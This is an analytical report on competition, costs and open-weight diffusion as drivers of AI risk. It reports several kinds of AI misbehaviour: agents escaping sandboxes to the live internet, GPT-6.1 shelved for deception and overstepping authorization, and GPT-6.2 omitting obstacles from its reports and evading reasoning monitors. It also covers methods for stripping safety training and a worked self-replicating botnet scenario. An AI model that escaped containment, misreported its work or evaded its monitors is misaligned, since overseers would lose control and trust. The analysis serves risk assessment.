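The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* states that the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Two weeks after describing them, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model. Its *path to astra* had promised stronger safeguards and more limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI restricted part of the product and kept selling the rest.

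A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, then resumed training on October 1.

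#### The shelved release and its successor

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. By shelving the model, OpenAI selected against the kind of trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favor.

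OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost less at its launch and scored higher on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. OpenAI stayed in the market after shelving the update because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra, but it was falling behind its rivals.

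OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after shelving its predecessor and a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new model largely on quality and price, citing a 20 percent cut in input and output prices and a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5 percent of the cost. Mynavi News adds that Fable's score in that comparison excludes nine tasks that a substitute model had taken over.

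OpenAI had cut off its models' internet access during training, strengthened the barriers around them and expanded its monitoring, but outside confirmation was incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

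The evidence that the model itself behaved better is weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety assessment of the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and adjusted which of them it refuses.

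Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so the omitted obstacles are a bad sign. But these results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which OpenAI had already released. GPT-6.2 could be worse than GPT-6 at reporting problems and still be much better than GPT-6.1. The results don't show whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 or accepted some of those problems.

They also don't establish that competition forced the release. OpenAI may have finished the work it thought necessary, and the timing so close to Anthropic's listing could be a coincidence. The episode does rule out a race so intense that no company can wait, because OpenAI accepted two short pauses in training and a delay of several weeks to an important product while its rivals moved ahead.

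A commentary on LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, doubts that such pauses mean much, because OpenAI could train most of GPT-6.1 within a week. If that is correct, a company can quickly make up the ground it loses in a short pause, so its willingness to stop for 11 days is weak evidence that it would stop for a year. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but so far it has kept that promise only for periods of this length.

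### How to tell whether the pressure is strong

An assessor should start with the size of the advantage and how long it would last. In November 2026 the leading models were close together on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62, according to Mynavi News, and Mowshowitz gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. The lead had changed hands within weeks, which doesn't look like a winner-take-all race. A company that fell behind could catch up, so it could wait a while to use a risky technology, though when the gap is small, even a short delay can lose it first place.

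That would change if a better model sped up the research that produces the next one, because a lead of a few weeks could then grow until nobody could close it. Competition over frontier models in data centres would be much closer to the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, and developers would have a stronger reason to cut corners. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic warned investors it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

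For the commercial agent, the assessor should look at the firms that use it as well as the companies that sell it. If a firm's competitors let their agents sign contracts overnight, it may feel it has to do the same. A useful test is what the firm would lose by requiring human approval for another six months. A few hours' delay on each invoice is a weak reason to give up control, but losing a large customer is a much stronger one.

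It also matters whether rivals can observe each other. They can see product launches but not training. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23. A competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for 22 days that the pause was still in force, twice as long as the pause lasted. That mistake would have encouraged restraint, but a company that expects to learn late that a rival has resumed training will be reluctant to stop because the rival promises to. The assessor should find out who could detect a breach, and whether they could do so before it gave the rival a decisive lead.

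Finally, it matters who suffers if the technology goes wrong. Harm to the deployer discourages use, as a fine would. In the original game, a company would abstain if it expected to lose more than 2 points from its own accidents. OpenAI lost money and time in the incidents of 2026, which helps explain why it paused without a law requiring it to. When the harm falls on strangers, the deployer has no such reason to hold back unless courts or regulators make it pay.

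The small self-replicating system is the worst case on this point. The owners of hijacked television boxes and the targets of attacks would bear nearly all the harm. Botnet operators already compete for the same vulnerable devices, so if one used a replicator to find new machines faster, the others could lose devices until they copied it. The operators have no agreement against using replicators, and the only penalty they face is arrest. But this pressure would begin only once a replicator outperformed their existing conventional software.

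## Judging how far cost and computing needs limit it

A company that wants to match a rival's AI model has to pay once to train it and again each time it produces an answer. Only a few companies can afford to train a resource-intensive system, but many more could afford to run one if they had the weights.

The language models GPT-3 and BLOOM illustrate the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, estimated that the final training run of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, used about $12 million of computing. It also estimated that running BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, cost $240 a day and that the model could write 150 million words in that time. At that rate, the money spent on training GPT-3 would keep one copy of BLOOM running for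 about 137 years.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Both costs fall over time because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models how this affects training. "Compute" means computing power, and compute efficiency is the performance that a dollar of training buys. When it improves, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer with the same budget gets a better model than before (the performance effect).

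Suppose that three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each model, that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reach today, and that efficiency triples every year. The richest developer has the capability now, the second gets it after 2.1 years, and the third after 4.2 years. By the time the third developer gets it, the richest developer's $100 million buys a model that would cost $10 billion today.

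In this model, the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, though they may not notice them without careful testing. Others can build the same thing after a limited period. Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to use that period to share information and prepare defenses. A leading developer can help by using its stronger model to find security flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, or by running far more copies than an attacker can afford.

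Defending with a more capable model fails where attacking is much easier than defending. Even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. This defense also becomes less useful once extra performance stops mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. Hacking badly secured devices could reach a similar limit. Once a model can take over a television box that has no password, a better model adds little for the attacker, and cheaper models will eventually be able to do the same.

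Three assumptions of the basic model are not quite true: that developers keep their budgets constant, benefit equally from new methods and use only models they have trained themselves. Leading developers have raised their spending quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite $4.6 million for training GPT-3 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes widen the gap, while hosted access and open weights narrow it.

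Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget to develop. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3. If a danger comes from a small, specialized model like that, the cost of training gives very little protection.

Caution by the leading developer also has limited effect on its own. If the richest developer finds a model uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, falling costs will still let others build a similar one later.

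### How long a high training cost lasts

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training cost falls from A to B in ln(A/B) ÷ ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. These are the times for a model that costs $100 million to train today:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
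| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Most older measurements are close to the slowest rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. They also report the company Mosaic's claim that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Cottier's cost estimates for GPT-3 and a later equivalent from Meta give a fall of about 2.7-fold a year.

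These rates depend heavily on the assumed starting price. Mosaic's figure of a tenth assumes that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, which puts Mosaic's own price at about $460,000. If GPT-3 cost $12 million, as Cottier thinks, that price implies fivefold progress a year.

The choice of models to compare matters even more. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the compute, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year or more. But Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise more than a hundredfold in a year.

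That figure is too high to use as a general rate. Epoch marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. It also estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used over seven times as much compute and still scored lower, so a comparison that starts from an inefficient model will exaggerate progress. And a developer that follows a leader can learn from it, so comparing the two measures how little compute a follower needs to catch up, not how fast methods improve at the frontier.

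Estimates also differ because some count only better algorithms while others include cheaper chips, and because most cover only the final training run. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments raises Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's cost from $12 million to $49 million.

An assessor can treat a threefold yearly fall in cost as the slow case and a sixteenfold fall as the fast one. Even in the slow case, in about four years a developer with $1 million could afford what costs $100 million today. That leaves time to prepare defenses, but cost can't be counted on as a permanent barrier.

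### What slowed the spread of GPT-3

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, to see what held other developers back. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. After 23 months, Meta succeeded in replicating GPT-3 and let outside researchers apply for the weights. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't managed it by the time of the study.

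Access to computing was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. On average, a project to build such a model spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Computing and expertise could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for computing, a developer needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. About four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough with $10 million, because they could afford more mistakes.

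DeepMind and Google already had the money and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. They hadn't done so mostly because they hadn't realized how useful it would be, or how predictably bigger models improve. This helps explain why publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up its imitators, followed by sponsored computing and then free software for training large models. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's publications, no one else would have made the same discovery for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

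Running such a model was much easier. Cottier thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run one on their own setup once its weights became available. He estimated that even the largest practical deployment would cost about a fifth as much as development, and concluded that controls should focus on development.

These are one researcher's estimates from a small number of cases, and many of his ranges are wide. The study is also four years old, and developers already know that large language models are useful. Publicity may still matter for a new kind of system, such as a working self-replicator.

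### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight equivalents now appear in much less than 23 months. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model wasn't significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

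The gap in scores leads to a similar estimate. Open models were eight points behind the frontier on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

The real lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It also warns that some outside companies may host the open models badly, which would make them look worse than they are.

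#### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

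The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both findings can be true, because a model only a few months behind the frontier can still be much weaker if the frontier has moved quickly.

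Results for the next version, GLM-5.3, were mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a harder test of exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, which could explain the difference. A follower may catch up on one skill much sooner than overall, so an assessor should measure the lag for the capability that makes the technology dangerous.

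AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 it recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability to date, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Applying Epoch's lag to GLM-5.3, released in August, would put it only at the level closed models had reached in January or February.

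### What fits on one graphics card

An open-weight model can still be too big for most people to run. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 performed as well as the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

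The models in Epoch's list have at most 33 billion parameters. With common compression, which stores each parameter in half a byte, a model of that size takes up 16.5 gigabytes and fits in the card's memory. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would need about 160 gigabytes with the same compression. The lag for the best open-weight model therefore doesn't apply to somebody with one gaming computer.

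Small models can also look better on a test than they are. A four-billion-parameter model from Tencent scored 61 percent on the science questions, one point above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from ten months earlier, but on a broader exam it scored 52 percent to Claude's 77. Epoch expects the lag in real use to be somewhat longer than its figures suggest, and long tasks like replication depend on more than answering questions. Epoch's comparison is more than a year old, and both small and frontier models have improved since then.

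### Distillation

Developers can avoid part of the training cost through distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and train a weaker model to produce similar outputs. This saves money because the stronger model's developer has already paid to find out which methods work. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so protecting them doesn't prevent it.

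DeepSeek used distillation openly in January 2025, when it trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. In Epoch's list, the original Qwen scored 47 percent on the science questions and the distilled version scored 62 percent, though both have the same number of parameters. Distillation can therefore make a capability available on smaller hardware as well as to poorer developers.

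Training on the outputs of other developers' models is one possible reason why open-weight models lag so little behind closed ones despite a large difference in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. By July 2026, US companies wanted the US government to regulate Chinese developers' use of US models' outputs for training, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

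The investment firm Sequoia Capital accepts part of this complaint in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It thinks distillation makes the expensive last step, from a strong model to a nearly leading one, much cheaper. But it also credits the Chinese labs' success to their researchers, their own strong base models and their substantial computing. It expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it, especially when a state backs it.

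The companies asking for regulation also compete with these models, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize distillation. Blocking distillation would be a clearer test of how much it matters. If open-weight models then fell years behind instead of months, distillation would have been the main reason they had kept up. Until then, an assessor should assume that any capability a company sells through an API can help others build a cheaper version.

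### Whether the best systems will stay expensive to run

Falling training costs would matter less if the best systems needed more and more computing to run, and there is some evidence that they do. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have led progress at the frontier since late 2024. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with six for models without this feature. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compares the cost of running benchmarks over time, finds that much recent progress required more costly models. Someone who has the weights but few chips would have to settle for shorter reasoning or fewer copies, and so would get less use from the model.

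But the price of any fixed level of performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year for leading models. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 in two to three years. Some of the drop comes from market forces such as competition between sellers, which wouldn't help someone running a stolen model on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that prices fell faster for some tasks than for others.

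The open-weight models in AISI's tests were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use advertised prices and cover only tasks that the cheaper model could do.

The counter-case therefore holds for the newest capabilities and for scale, since a rich developer will be able to do things that nobody else can yet afford and run many more copies. It is much weaker for harms that require only one success. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could pay that without owning a data centre. An assessor should estimate how much inference the harm itself would take, which may be far less than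 a company needs to serve its customers.

### Cost in the three cases

Training cost does little to slow the spread of commercial autonomous agents, because a vendor that can't afford to train a model can build on open weights. Running cost matters more, since firms will compare it with what they pay their staff. A job that an agent does for $10 today may cost $1 or $2 next year at the same quality. If price is the only thing stopping customers from letting agents start helper agents or work all night, it probably won't stop them for long.

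Cost does the most to limit the spread of a frontier model kept in a data centre, which is why export controls and checks on cloud customers focus on computing. How long that limit lasts depends on who is trying to catch up. A well-funded company may need less than a year to build a model with similar abilities, while a small group training from scratch may need several years. If the weights get out, only the cost of running the model still limits its spread.

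The small self-replicating system avoids both costs by using published weights and other people's devices, so its limit is the size of the model. The key figure is the smallest number of parameters a model needs to reliably complete every step of replication, and distillation could lower it without a breakthrough at the frontier. Epoch's lag of six to twelve months is probably too short here, because a cheap television box has far less memory and processing power than a $2,500 graphics card.

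## Judging how copies leave the developer: open release, leaks and theft

High training costs no longer limit who can get a model once its weights are out, whether the developer published them, an insider leaked them or a thief took them. An assessor has to judge how likely this is and what people could then do that they can't do already.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can't recall weights after publishing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that download sites can remove the file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them directly. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, because a copy on someone's own computer sends the developer no data. The developer can publish a corrected version if a dangerous flaw turns up, but anyone who wants to exploit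 the flaw will keep the old one.

People can also remove a model's safety training with little effort, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A small number of harmful examples can train a model to stop refusing, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Even harmless fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can accidentally weaken refusals. Other methods try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most users don't need these skills, since one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so these points come partly from people whose employer benefits from open release.

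Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because fine-tuning can't easily add knowledge the model never acquired. But Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies while it is running. This makes filtering less useful against self-replicating systems, since the harness Guan and colleagues built gives small models the technical facts they lack.

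### Hosted access and the degrees in between

A company that hosts its model can withdraw it within hours. On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

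Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. It objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on June 26 and lifted the rest four days later. According to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards.

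Hosting also lets a company restrict access to a model without ending it. Fable 5 passes some questions about hacking and biology to an older model, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Users can find ways to bypass these safeguards, and Anthropic doubts that any provider can make a model fully resistant. But a company that hosts its model can respond when it discovers a bypass.

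Between a private model and a free download there are several degrees of access:

| Who has access | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners, through the developer's servers | Claude Mythos Preview | Monitor each partner and end its access |
| The public, with approval needed for sensitive functions | GPT-6 Astra | Refuse requests and close accounts |
| Approved people, who download the weights | The first LLaMA | Choose who gets the first copies |
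| Anyone, by download | GLM-5.3 | Publish a newer version and hope people switch |

A developer loses the most control when it first hands over a model's file, even if only to approved researchers, because it can no longer reverse its decision.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an assessor should also ask whether people can use what a developer has released. That depends on how much computing they can afford, how easy the model is to operate, and how well it suits their purpose. A simple interface may therefore help an unskilled criminal more than a large file of weights would.

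Their figures can be applied to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the full model has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20 percent more memory than storing its weights, so GLM-5.3 would need roughly 900 gigabytes, or 12 Nvidia H100 cards. Buying the cards at about $25,000 each would cost $300,000, but if a cloud company rents them out for $3 an hour each, an attacker could use all 12 for $36 an hour. The model therefore needs too much hardware to run on hijacked television boxes, but a criminal could still afford to rent that hardware for an afternoon.

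### Why developers publish anyway

Publishing a model can win users from a stronger rival. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes several commercial motives in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*. If many people build on a company's model, it may become the standard, outside developers may improve it for free, and the company may sell licenses later. Developers that trail the leader probably gain the most, because few customers will pay full price for the second-best hosted model. A Chinese developer can also attract foreign firms that would not send their data to its servers.

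Outside researchers also benefit from open weights. Some work on how models function inside requires the weights, and scientists can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the company retires it. Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

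Governments have strategic reasons to encourage publication. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards. The June order gave other countries a reason to want open models too, since a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight by a decision made in Washington.

Some developers publish on principle. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that openness is a deep personal and professional value for many AI researchers. Supporters of openness also think a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone else's AI may do.

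These motives can change with a company's position. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but three months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish highly capable models in 2026, but in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

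### The dispute over marginal risk

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness had been good for most software and that existing models probably weren't capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they thought AI would benefit less than other software from having many people find and fix its flaws. Flaws in a model are slow to study and hard to repair, and nobody can make users install the repair. They recommended releasing such models in stages, giving researchers controlled access, and reconsidering publication once society had better defenses.

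Kapoor and colleagues replied that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Marginal risk can still be a reason against release. They found it was low for using open models to search for software flaws, but considerable for open image models, which people were already using to make fake sexual pictures of real individuals.

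The NTIA took a position between the two. In its full report, published in July 2024, it concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at that time, but it didn't rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Seger and Kapoor accept that publication is irreversible, so their main disagreement is about what to do before the evidence is available. A developer that waits can still publish if the model proves harmless, though people lose some months of benefits, whereas a developer that publishes can't take the model back if it proves dangerous. This favors waiting when a good test could settle the question soon. It is a poor argument for waiting indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh the benefits of release against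 the risks, so it can't settle the decision alone.

Newer evidence has weakened their verdict on hacking. In 2024 they knew of no malicious users who had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But in Z.ai's own tests in August 2026, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored even Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. The same week, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent may still call a closed model, so the attack is limited evidence about open weights.

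Other results are more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. The most serious result a model could achieve was running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not do this in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average when testers switched off their safeguards. eWeek reports that Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, whose maintainers can now repair them.

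OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in giving this warning, just as Z.ai has an interest in presenting its model as helpful to defenders. The independent tests support a view between the two, that open models add real risk by making flaws easier to find but, so far, add much less by helping with the hardest attacks.

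For self-replication, a weaker open model can be more dangerous than a stronger hosted one. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on hijacked machines, so it needed weights it could copy. Closed models that are better at hacking can't be used this way unless their weights are leaked or stolen.

### The test applied to a small replicator

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with 9 billion parameters that can do most of what replication requires. It can install itself on a new machine, start running and plan its next move, but it usually fails to break into devices. The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' test show what an assessor would need to find out.

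The assessor first names the threat and who would carry it out, in this case a criminal who launches a self-replicating system on household devices. An accidental launch needs a separate assessment, because Kapoor and colleagues consider only deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This leaves a gap, because a system that starts replicating by accident could spread without any company's help only if it had access to its weights.

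The assessor then considers the risk that exists without the new model. Criminals can already build botnets as large as Kimwolf with conventional software, so the new model may add very little risk if the assessor measures it only by the number of hijacked devices. The model could add more if it finds new ways to break into devices or keeps running after its operator is arrested.

The assessor then considers existing defenses. Internet providers can block a botnet's traffic, but police can't stop a replicator by seizing its control servers if it doesn't use any.

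The fourth step, assessing the evidence of marginal risk, requires a calculation. Suppose that making a new copy involves four tasks, and the new model succeeds at three of them 90 percent of the time but breaks into devices only 5 percent of the time. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4 percent. This figure understates the risk, because a criminal who has a conventional program for breaking in can use it for that task. If the program works 40 percent of the time, the chance rises to 29 percent. With ten attempts before defenders remove it, each copy would make 2.9 new ones on average, and the population would grow.

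How much the new release adds to this risk depends on which models are already public. If an existing model does the other three steps just as well, the criminal can already get 2.9 copies for each one launched, and the release adds nothing. If the best existing model succeeds at each of those steps only half the time, the criminal gets 0.5 copies, so the population dies out without the new release but grows with it.

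Small improvements can also add up. Suppose developers publish a series of models that succeed at those three steps 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. The number of new copies rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9. Each developer can say its model is only slightly better than the last, yet the third model takes the number above 1. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. An assessor should therefore compare a new model with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with its latest rival.

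The fifth step is to assess how easily people could defend against the added risk. A patch could protect a laptop within days, but it wouldn't protect the many television boxes that their owners can't update. Defenders could use the new model to find vulnerable devices, though that helps only if someone can then fix or disconnect them.

The success rates above are invented, and real ones would depend on the harness, the devices and how hard the attacker tries. Testers should therefore fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and give it the best available tools. OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained them for dangerous biology and hacking tasks and compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

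If several public models already perform equally well on such a test, withholding this one would achieve little. If this model would be the first to raise the reproduction number above 1, the developer should hold it back until defenders have dealt with the devices it could use.

### Leaks by people with access

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them directly with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't stop the sharing. Within days, a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In March, researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a version they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions.

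Meta checked applicants before letting them download LLaMA, but it couldn't control what they did with the files, and the models leaked. The leak shows why giving approved researchers access through a hosted service is much safer than letting them download a model. It is weaker evidence about how much harm a leak can do, because the leaked models were far less capable than current ones and Meta itself published the more capable Llama 2 four months later.

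Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. A developer that gives its weights to customers has to trust their employees as well as its own.

### Theft and the security of weights

RAND, an American research organization, published a guide to protecting weights in 2024 under the title *Securing AI Model Weights*. It describes 38 ways to attack them, including bribing employees and breaking into the building. It also defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

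| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The security level a model needs depends on who would want to steal it. Few criminals could run a stolen frontier model at scale, but a government or a rival company could, so a developer that stops at level 3 is still vulnerable to the most likely thieves. RAND judged that level 5 wasn't yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies.

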